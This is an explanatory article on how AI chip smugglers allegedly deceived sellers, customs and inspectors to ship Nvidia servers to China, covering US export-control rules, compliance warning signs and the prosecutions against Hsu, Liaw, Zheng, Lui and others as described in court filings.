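# How AI chip smugglers hid their shipments, according to court filings

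## Where export controls depend on what the buyer says

AI chip smuggling is the export of advanced computing chips to a restricted country, usually China, without the licence US law requires. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, an American company whose products AI developers around the world use to train and run their models. The US Commerce Department has required licences for the most powerful chips since October 2022, and since 2025 federal prosecutors have charged a series of people with shipping them to China anyway.

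A diverted shipment usually begins as an ordinary sale. A company orders computers from a manufacturer, states who will use them and where, and takes delivery. Diversion means sending the goods to a user or destination other than the one declared. To hide it, a smuggler has to satisfy everyone who looks at the order along the way, and most of those people rely on what someone else has told them.

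### The hardware and the licence

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw images for video games, but the same arithmetic also suits neural networks. Nvidia mounts its data-centre GPUs, usually eight at a time, on a baseboard, a large circuit board that links them so they can share one task. A manufacturer such as Super Micro or Dell then builds a server by fitting the baseboard into a metal chassis with ordinary processors, memory, network cards, fans and power supplies. A server with eight recent GPUs can weigh more than 100 kilograms and cost several hundred thousand dollars.

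The licence requirement applies to any system containing a listed chip, as well as to the chip itself. Nvidia confirmed this when the rules grew stricter in October 2023, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips* (2023).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips, including the A100 and H100. In response, Nvidia made versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, and sold them to China for about a year. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales by removing link speed from the criteria.

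The remaining test was mainly a measure of raw speed called "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 312 × 16, or 4,992, above the 4,800 threshold for data-centre chips. On 23 October 2023 the government told Nvidia that the new controls applied immediately to products above that threshold, weeks before the general effective date, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

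| Nvidia model | Total processing performance (approx.) | Licence needed for China since | BIS review of applications since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2022 | Case by case, on conditions |
| H100 | 15,800 | 2022 | Case by case, on conditions |
| A800, H800 | 5,000 and 15,800 | October 2023 | Case by case, on conditions |
| H200 | 15,800 | Its release | Case by case, on conditions |
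| B200 | 36,000 | Its release | Presumption of denial |

"China" in these rules includes Hong Kong. Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. BIS repeated this in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters had asked whether the rule still applied. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore a restricted buyer, and a seller who checks only the delivery address will miss this.

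### The rules in December 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Before then, BIS presumed it would deny applications to export such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

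To qualify for the easier standard, the applicant has to certify that American customers will not wait longer because of the sale, and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what the US market receives. The buyer has to screen the people who will use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. The easier standard covers only exports from the United States to users in China. The presumption of denial still applies to goods that reach China from a third country and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

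In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). In its third quarter, Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

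The January 2026 rule changed how officials weigh licence applications, but it did not remove the need for a licence or make earlier unlicensed shipments lawful. Sending H100 servers to Hong Kong without a licence was an offence in 2024 and still is.

The rules for countries other than China have changed more. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, this restored the situation of December 2024, when exporters could sell freely to many destinations but faced strict controls on sales to China and certain other country groups. Malaysia and Singapore were among the countries to which they could sell freely.

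Since 19 November 2026, under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s.

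### One order, from quotation to inspection

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia ordered fifty H200 servers from a manufacturer in California in the summer of 2025, when some sales to Malaysia still needed no licence. The manufacturer could ship without a licence if the company would use the servers itself and had no Chinese parent, but not if the real user was in China. The servers, the price and the delivery address would be the same in both cases. Whether the sale was legal would depend on who would use the servers, which the buyer would know but the manufacturer would have to find out.

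The buyer first asks for a quote, giving a company name, an address, a quantity and a delivery date. The sales staff have only this information to rely on, and they have an incentive to make the sale.

Before accepting an order, the manufacturer asks for an end-user statement, a signed document in which the buyer names who will use the goods and where. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, May 2025) lists what the statement should contain. The buyer should give its line of business, its role in the deal (purchaser, intermediary or end user), the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters of its own parent company and of the end user's. It should say whether it will use, stock or resell the goods, and name any party it will resell them to. It should also promise to follow US export rules and to require its customers to do the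 same. An identifiable person should sign the statement and give a title and telephone number. BIS offers this as good practice, and sellers who already use their own forms may keep them.

The statement goes to the manufacturer's compliance staff, whose job is to doubt it. For them the Bureau of Industry and Security listed eleven warning signs, most of them about who the customer is:

- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or its purchases rose sharply after that date.
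- Its address is a private home, although the order is far too large for personal use.
- It has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language.
- It shares an address, or nearly so, with a party on a US government blacklist.
- The stated end user's address belongs to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips need a licence.

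Other signs concern the goods' destination. One is that nobody will disclose the final installation address or the parent company's location. Another is that the consignee, the receiver named on the shipping papers, is a freight company, mail centre or other business with no use for AI servers. It is also a sign if the data centre cannot confirm that it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run the machines, or if a cloud provider will not confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China.

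BIS advises sellers to check when the customer was founded and who owns it, and to get written assurance from the data centre that the end user may operate there. It also recommends visiting the site or using an independent auditor instead. It advises extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough to power somewhat fewer than a thousand eight-GPU servers. An older list of warning signs in the same regulations includes customers who offer cash for an expensive item or decline routine installation and maintenance.

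A seller can check some of these signs on its own, using company registers, maps and its sales history. For others, it has to ask the buyer, and a buyer who lies in the end-user statement can lie again. Even the independent checks start from the name the buyer supplied. A seller can use them to confirm that the company in Malaysia exists and owns a building, but it is much harder to learn from outside whether the company is buying for somebody else.

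The law gives the seller a reason to check what the buyer says. Nobody may go ahead with a transaction "with knowledge" that a violation is about to occur. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. BIS warns exporters in its guidance that they may not "self-blind". A seller whom the buyer truly fooled has a defence to a criminal charge, but BIS can still impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving knowledge.

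The buyer then pays through its bank, which sends the money to the manufacturer's bank, perhaps through other banks. The banks see names, countries, amounts and sometimes an invoice. They never see the servers, and they rely on the account holder's description of what the money buys.

For a shipment from the United States, someone must then file an electronic export declaration in the Automated Export System, which the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection use to record what leaves the country. The declaration names the exporter, the final consignee and the country of ultimate destination, describes and values the goods, and gives either a licence number or a code meaning that the goods need no licence. BIS estimates that one filing takes three minutes. The exporter may file the declaration or instruct a freight forwarder, the company that arranges the transport, to file it.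 In some sales the foreign buyer picks the forwarder who files. Customs officers can hold and open a shipment, but for most cargo they rely on the declaration, which the filer based on the end-user statement.

The freight forwarder collects the crates and books space on a plane or ship. Its staff can check the number, weight and labels of the crates against the packing list, but they normally have no reason to open them. They deliver the crates to the consignee named in the shipping papers.

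In Malaysia the consignee signs for the goods, and the manufacturer files the receipt as proof of delivery. If the servers then travel on towards China by lorry or air, US law treats that as a "reexport", which needs a licence just as a direct export does. But no US customs officer checks goods at that border. The consignee or its agent writes the papers for the second journey, and the manufacturer does not receive a copy.

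The machines can still be inspected in two ways after they ship. The manufacturer, or an auditor working for it, may visit the data centre and compare the servers' serial numbers with its sales records. The Commerce Department may also carry out a post-shipment verification, in which one of its officers or an embassy colleague checks whether the goods are where the exporter declared. These visits cover a small share of exports. The consignee has to let the inspectors in and show them the equipment, and in many countries the host government has to consent.

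Some companies try to mislead these officers. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a BIS rule that added companies from six countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to which US exports need a special licence. BIS's reasons included evasive or misleading behaviour during end-use checks, a category that covers post-shipment verification. The rule concerned American goods in general, with Russia a prominent destination, so it doesn't show how often this happens with AI chips.

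### The parties a smuggler has to deceive

The order passes five kinds of outsider who could stop it or report it.

| Party | Whose word it relies on | What it can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, including its compliance staff | The buyer's, in the order and the end-user statement | Company registers, addresses, websites, past sales |
| Customs | The exporter's or forwarder's, in the export declaration | The cargo, if officers choose to open it |
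| Carrier (forwarder, airline or shipping line) | The exporter's and the consignee's, in the shipping papers | Number, weight and labels of the boxes |
| Auditor or government inspector | The consignee's, about which machines are which | The machines and their serial numbers |
| Bank | The account holder's, in invoices and payment instructions | Names, countries and amounts on the transfers |

Each of the first four tends to rely on what the one before it accepted. A false end user in the buyer's statement can lead to a false consignee or destination in the declaration, and then to a false address on the crate, even if nobody after the buyer lies. The inspector is the exception, because documents alone can't hide missing servers from someone who visits the site.

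Smugglers also have fewer parties to deceive when one of the five joins the scheme. A reseller who knows where the goods are going can vouch for the order to its supplier, the manufacturer, and to customs.

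## The prosecutions and how far each has been proved

Most of what the public knows about how smugglers deceived sellers, customs officers and inspectors comes from papers that prosecutors filed in court. The facts in a complaint, which gives an agent's reasons for an arrest, or in an indictment are only allegations. A defendant who pleads guilty before a judge admits the facts accepted in the plea, but the admission counts only against that defendant.

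### What each kind of filing can show

A federal case often begins with a criminal complaint. An agent swears an affidavit, a written statement under oath, to persuade a magistrate judge that there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. The judge hears only the government's side. Affidavits often quote invoices, shipping records and messages at length because the agent has to explain the basis for each belief, but they need to include only enough evidence to justify the charge.

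In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles filed a complaint charging Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a small California company called ALX Solutions, with exporting Nvidia chips to China without a licence. In March 2026 prosecutors in Georgia filed complaints accusing Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of ordering servers for China in the names of Thai companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

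After an arrest on a complaint, prosecutors normally have 30 days to obtain an indictment, unless the defendant agrees to wait or waives the right to one. Defendants do not enter pleas to a felony complaint. In December 2025 the government announced complaints against Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Early in 2026 The Wire China, a business magazine, reported that both had pleaded not guilty and would face a jury in Houston. Their cases had therefore moved past the complaint stage, although most of the published detail still comes from the complaints.

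An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens that meets in secret. At least twelve must find probable cause, the same standard the magistrate judge applies to a complaint. Prosecutors choose what the panel hears, and defence lawyers take no part. A trial jury hears both sides and may convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Indictments can also reveal less than complaints about where the evidence came from, since prosecutors may state what they intend to prove without explaining how they know it.

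Three of the cases rest on indictments:

- In Tampa, a grand jury indicted Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen in November 2025 over chips bought through a company with an estate agent's name.
- In Los Angeles, agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of a company called Earthmade Computer, on a three-count indictment on 1 October 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).
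- In New York, prosecutors unsealed an indictment in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the allegations.

Prosecutors can return to the grand jury for a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and may add defendants, charges or facts. It shows how the government's theory has developed but meets no higher standard of proof than the original. The New York prosecutors unsealed one on 8 December 2026, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment* (2026). They added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed,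 a cloud-computing company in Singapore, and its customers.

Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three counts: conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, conspiracy to smuggle goods, and conspiracy to defraud the United States. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) lists the counts; its newsroom produced the article with AI tools from official and press reports. Liaw and Chang faced the same counts in March.

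A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors can win a conviction even if no goods left the country. The Georgia case depends on this, because neither of its two orders went through. To "defraud the United States" here means to obstruct a government agency's work by deceit, even if nobody lost money.

Singapore's prosecutors instead charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. To win, prosecutors have to prove that the men lied to the suppliers, but not that any server reached China.

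A guilty plea is better evidence than any of these accusations, because a federal judge has to question the defendant and find that facts support the plea before accepting it. Prosecutors and the defendant also usually sign an agreement in which the defendant accepts a written account of the offence. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The account Hsu accepted covers his purchases, his payments and the false end users he gave the seller.

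Even a guilty plea is an imperfect record of what happened, because lawyers negotiate the wording and a defendant may accept it partly in the hope of a shorter sentence. Hsu's plea also proves nothing against Gong or Yuan, whom the government accuses of conspiring separately with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company.

### What the filings leave out

The Justice Department generally avoids naming people and companies it has not charged. Its March announcement of the New York case refers to Super Micro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer" and to the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers as "Company-1". Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released the same day, identified the company as the manufacturer and noted that it was not a defendant. The December indictment refers several times to an "Owner-1". According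 to the Associated Press, as Inquisitr relays it, the description appears to match Megaspeed's former head, whom prosecutors do not accuse of wrongdoing.

The Wire China, a magazine, identified Hsu's supplier as Lenovo, the Chinese-American computer maker, and found no indication in the court documents that the company took part in the scheme. Lenovo told the magazine that the buyer had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The Shenzhen company that received Hsu's first shipment remained unnamed.

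Almost none of the filings include the defence's account. Liaw has denied the charges, but his lawyers do not have to set out their case before trial. Megaspeed has described itself as a "legitimate and lawful business" and said that it was conducting an internal inquiry. Super Micro's independent directors finished their own investigation in August 2026 and reported no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, observed that the company gave few details of the findings. Super Micro did dismiss some employees for breaking company policy or its code of conduct. The finding about current managers does not address what Liaw knew, because he had left in March.

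Prosecutors also withhold information, sometimes to protect an investigation. They kept Hsu's plea sealed for about two months, until after agents had arrested Gong and Yuan. In the Gong complaint, an agent wrote that investigators had "received information" about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse but did not identify the source.

Most people learn of these cases from press releases, which add statements by officials that can go further than the summary of the charges. The announcement of Lui's arrest opens with an accusation that he smuggled servers to China. Further down, an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government", a more serious claim about who the customer was.

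### The cases in December 2026

The table below lists the American cases, the Singapore prosecution and one case from Taiwan. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported the Taiwanese case, in which prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips, a newer version of the B200, had entered China. Where the last column gives only a charge or an arrest, the case may have progressed since the date shown.

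| Case | Court | Period of conduct | Hardware | Value | Countries on the route | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Singapore | 2023–2024 | Dell and Super Micro servers | About $390 million sold | Singapore, Malaysia | Three men charged, February 2025 |
| Geng | Los Angeles | October 2022–July 2025 | H100s and other Nvidia chips | Tens of millions of dollars shipped | Singapore, Malaysia | Geng and Yang arrested, August 2025 |
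| Ho | Tampa | September 2023–November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100 systems and 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million received from China | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people indicted, November 2025 |
| Hsu | Houston | October 2024–May 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Singapore, Hong Kong | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Gong, Yuan | Houston | Up to May 2025 | Relabelled Nvidia GPUs | Over $50 million seized, including in the Hsu case | Canada, Hong Kong | Both pleaded not guilty (reported early 2026) |
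| Zheng | Atlanta | May 2023–2024 | 750 servers, then 500 more | About $170 million in the first order; none delivered | Thailand | Zheng arrested, Kelly and English surrendered, March 2026 |
| Liaw | New York | October 2023–December 2025 | Super Micro servers with restricted Nvidia chips | About $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaits trial; Chang and Shao fugitives |
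| Lui | Los Angeles | Before October 2026 | Nvidia servers | Over $300 million smuggled | Malaysia, Singapore | Lui arrested, October 2026 |
| Keelung case | Keelung, Taiwan | Before August 2026 | 130 B300 servers | 74 servers diverted; no price reported | Not reported | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |

The conduct in the table is alleged, except for what Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have admitted. The route in the Lui case comes from two press reports. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) traces it from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, and *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) also mentions Singapore.

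Some of the American cases have probably gone further than the table shows. On 1 December 2026 EconoTimes reported that the five prosecutions it had reviewed included guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence, but it did not specify which cases the judgments and the decision came from. A criminal judgment normally records a conviction and a sentence, so a court may already have sentenced one or more defendants. Hsu is a likely candidate, because his sentencing was scheduled for 18 February 2026. The decision on evidence could matter more, because if a judge excludes material that an agent relied on in an affidavit, prosecutors may be unable to prove at trial what they alleged at the arrest.

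### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. Sun also pleaded not guilty at that hearing, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. Liaw was released on a $5 million bond, and Judge Edgardo Ramos set the trial for 2 November.

The trial was postponed. In June, Liaw's lawyer told the court that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, an order to hand over documents, and that its response could include material useful to the defence. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that the new date was March 2027, and Gerut gave the same date in August. EconoTimes has since reported that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, but did not say whether that is the trial. The superseding indictment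 could change the timetable again, since it contains new allegations for his lawyers to answer.

Sun changed his plea to guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that he admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Prosecutors had not included the obstruction count in March. They had accused Sun of helping to set up dummy servers before a Commerce Department inspection and of making false statements to the inspecting officer.

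He pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, but any cooperation terms were still undisclosed two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. EconoTimes, which dates the plea agreement to 12 November, reported that Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, some months after Liaw's expected trial. When a defendant may testify, sentencing often follows the trial so that the judge can take the testimony into account.

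Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no conspiracy, because he has admitted agreeing with at least one other person to break the law. It does not establish that Liaw was that person, and prosecutors cannot use it as proof of Liaw's guilt. They can call Sun as a witness, but Liaw's lawyers can then tell the jury that Sun hopes for a lighter sentence. Sun's testimony could bear directly on the December allegations that Liaw asked him to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company and told him in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

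Chang and Shao may never answer the charges. Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and the Associated Press reported that Shao was believed to be in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China, and its federal courts do not try a defendant who has never appeared in court. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports the government's claim that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. A jury might hear some of the evidence about Shao at Liaw's trial, but it would not decide whether Shao was guilty.

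### Value bought, diverted and seized

The dollar figures in these cases measure different things. Some are the price of what a company bought, some are the price of what then went to China, and others are the value of what agents seized.

The difference is largest in the New York case. In March the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. It gave a value for diverted goods only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total purchases, allegedly went to China. The true share may be much larger, but the announcement gives no total of diverted goods for the whole scheme.

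Press reports often treat the larger number as the amount smuggled. In December, ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) described a scheme to divert around $2.5 billion worth of servers. Inquisitr used similar words for the March charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's December announcement is less specific, describing a "multibillion-dollar conspiracy to procure servers". That phrase refers to buying servers, so it doesn't show how much reached China. The March and December totals may not cover the same machines, since the later charges include orders for Megaspeed.

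The $160 million figure in Hsu's case includes both successful and failed exports. The U.S. Department of Justice uses it for chips that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export", while The Wire China describes it as the price of more than 7,000 GPUs that Hsu initially agreed to buy. His first purchase, 60 baseboards of H100s for $10.8 million, travelled through Singapore to Hong Kong. He then ordered 300 baseboards for $55.6 million, but Commerce Department agents detained the first 32 in Atlanta in February 2025. Some of the other conspirators' relabelled goods went to Canada and the rest ended up with the government. The Wire China does not give a value for either portion.

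In the Texas investigation, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. That sum is separate from the more than $50 million that Hsu and Hao Global received in wire transfers that originated in China.

The Georgia case involves a large order but no diversion. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, of which 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He paid more than $20 million towards them in January 2024, but the sale collapsed when the chip's manufacturer could not verify the end user in Thailand. A second order, for 500 servers, failed later that year.

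Dennis reports $3.89 million in wire transfers from China in the Ho case and $176 million in the Lui case, where prosecutors value the smuggled servers at more than $300 million. Dennis warns that the case figures measure different things, but still adds four of them to get roughly $974 million in "diverted chips and servers". That total combines $510 million from a few weeks of the New York case, $300 million from Lui's case, $160 million from Hsu's, which includes failed exports, and the Ho payments, which don't measure the value of the goods. The true amount diverted in the four cases could be higher or lower.

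## False documents given to sellers and customs

Prosecutors describe false paperwork given mainly to the companies that sold the servers and to customs officers. Buyers allegedly told sellers that someone outside China would use the machines. In several cases, exporters or their agents also gave customs officers papers that described the goods as something else.

### The Thai orders in the Zheng case

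The Georgia complaints show in unusual detail how a seller came to doubt a buyer. English ran an IT distributor in Georgia, Kelly ran a consulting firm in New York, and Zheng ran a Hong Kong company that "supposedly" sold fitness electronics, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Despite the word "Indicts" in that headline, the charges were still in complaints, not indictments, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

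In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, from a California manufacturer for $170 million. He said he was acting for a company in Thailand, where exporters could send such servers without a licence. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or any other country with heightened export requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

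The court papers include a purchase order dated 29 December 2023, with the seller's name blacked out. CRN matched the model number to a Super Micro server. The order was for 232 servers at a total of $61,788,560, or $266,330 each. The average price in the October order was lower, at about $227,000 per server, perhaps because 150 of those machines had no controlled chip. The purchase order may have been a first instalment of the larger deal, but neither CRN nor the Justice Department explains how the two are related.

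In January 2024, with a compliance review approaching, English asked the manufacturer to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The manufacturer replied on 26 January that Zheng's company was based in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. It also reminded English that American companies could not sell to businesses or end users headquartered in China.

The manufacturer needed no investigator to spot this. It only had to compare the supposed buyer with the people discussing the purchase.

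In early February the chip's manufacturer, probably Nvidia, tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. Its employees voiced suspicions about the sale, and the manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded English's payment. Early that year somebody also anonymously emailed BIS, accusing English's company of trying to send the manufacturer's products to China and attaching screenshots of his correspondence with Zheng and others. CRN does not report whether either company knew of the tip.

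English tried again in April 2024 in the name of a second Thai company. He signed an "End User Certification" stating that this company would use the goods itself. The U.S. Department of Justice describes the order as 500 servers, while CRN describes it as 500 H100 GPUs, which would fill only about 63 eight-GPU servers. This deal also failed, but the department does not say why.

Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its "due diligence process works well". The review stopped the first order, but only after the manufacturer had taken a $20 million payment. It is unclear what would have happened if English had not drawn attention to Zheng by asking to add him to the emails.

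The two certifications are weaker evidence against Kelly and Zheng than against English, who signed them. The department does not allege that Kelly or Zheng signed either one. Because no servers were delivered, prosecutors have to prove where the defendants meant to send them. For this, they rely heavily on a group chat found on Kelly's phone.

### False end users in completed sales

The alleged lies to suppliers in the Singapore fraud case resemble English's, but in the Singapore case the suppliers delivered. K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's home affairs minister, said the investigation began with an anonymous tip and did not depend on US export controls, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

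Fortune also cites a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and verify that those customers still had their servers. The Singapore charges followed about two months later, but Shanmugam credited the tip, not an audit.

Hsu has admitted lying to a seller. When he bought his first 60 baseboards in October 2024, he told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen, according to The Wire China. When he tried to export the 32 baseboards through Atlanta in February 2025, he named an AI company in Thailand as the customer, but the real customer was a Hong Kong logistics company.

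Hsu's company, Hao Global, gave vacant office suites in Sugar Land, Texas, as its business addresses, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The US attorney said at a news conference that the company had "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025), a south Texas public broadcaster. Visiting the suites or asking for the company's accounts could have raised doubts about a buyer ordering $160 million worth of chips.

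A search of the company register might have been less useful, because a seller who looked only at Hao Global's founding date would have seen a ten-year-old company. Hsu founded it in November 2014 but did no business through it until October 2024, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

Lenovo evidently asked Hsu who the end user was, since he had to invent one. It is not publicly known whether the company checked his answer. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" and that it has a rigorous compliance programme. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked whether the company should have looked harder. BIS did not publish its list of warning signs for AI chip sales until May 2025, when Hsu's purchases were ending, but a vacant office would have been a reason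 for caution even without that list.

Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises companies to identify the end user of AI chips even when the buyer is American, and to consider asking for an end-user certificate. A certificate alone would not have exposed Hsu, since he and others had produced false ones claiming that the chips would stay in the United States, according to Click2Houston. But such a certificate gives prosecutors a specific false statement to present in court.

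The Lui indictment also concerns lies to sellers. A prosecutor quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice announcement accused Lui of using "false paperwork and shipments through third countries". According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), the paperwork consisted of documents that Lui and others allegedly gave American manufacturers, stating that the servers would go to permitted end users in places that needed no licence.

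In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. In March an alleged co-conspirator wrote to a Malaysian government official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

If the email is genuine and accurate, it is strong evidence that the servers did not stay with a permitted end user. It does not show what Lui knew when he placed the order two months earlier, although the government alleges that he knew the real users were in China. The manufacturer could not have found the email in any public record. Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade, Lui's company, also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are unlikely to use AI servers, but the manufacturer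 would not normally have seen payments to Earthmade.

In the Liaw case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants and executives at Company-1 prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user. This was harder to detect because Company-1 did buy the servers, so confirming that the customer existed would not have exposed the false records. Two of the defendants also worked for the manufacturer, which was supposed to check the customer.

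### What the export papers called the goods

An export declaration describes the goods and lists their Export Control Classification Number, a code that shows where an item falls on the US control list. H100 and H200 baseboards fall under 4A090.a, and a single A100 falls under 3A090.a. Exporters or their agents must file a declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and knowingly filing false information is a federal crime.

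Affidavits by two Commerce Department agents give the most detail about false declarations. O'Neill (2025) set out the case against Gong in *Criminal Complaint*, and Fox (2025) set out the case against Yuan in a separate *Criminal Complaint*. The table compares the descriptions they found with those reported in the Hsu and Lui cases.

| Shipment | Description on the papers | Contents, according to investigators | Stated destination |
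|---|---|---|---|
| Exports to Canada, March–May 2025 (Gong and Yuan complaints) | "Adapter group", "adapter module", "adapter board" | Relabelled Nvidia GPUs, inferred from matching labels | An air freight facility near Toronto airport |
| Three pallets, March 2025 (Gong and Yuan complaints) | "Sandkyan Adapter Group" | Nvidia GPUs, inferred from the description | Hong Kong |
| One pallet, June 2025 (Yuan complaint) | "Contactors Controller, Non-Hazardous" and "PCIE Modules" | 85 A100s, confirmed by opening the boxes | Germany, later changed to Taiwan |
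| Hsu's exports, 2024–2025 | "Adapters" or "computer servers" | H100s and H200s | Not reported |
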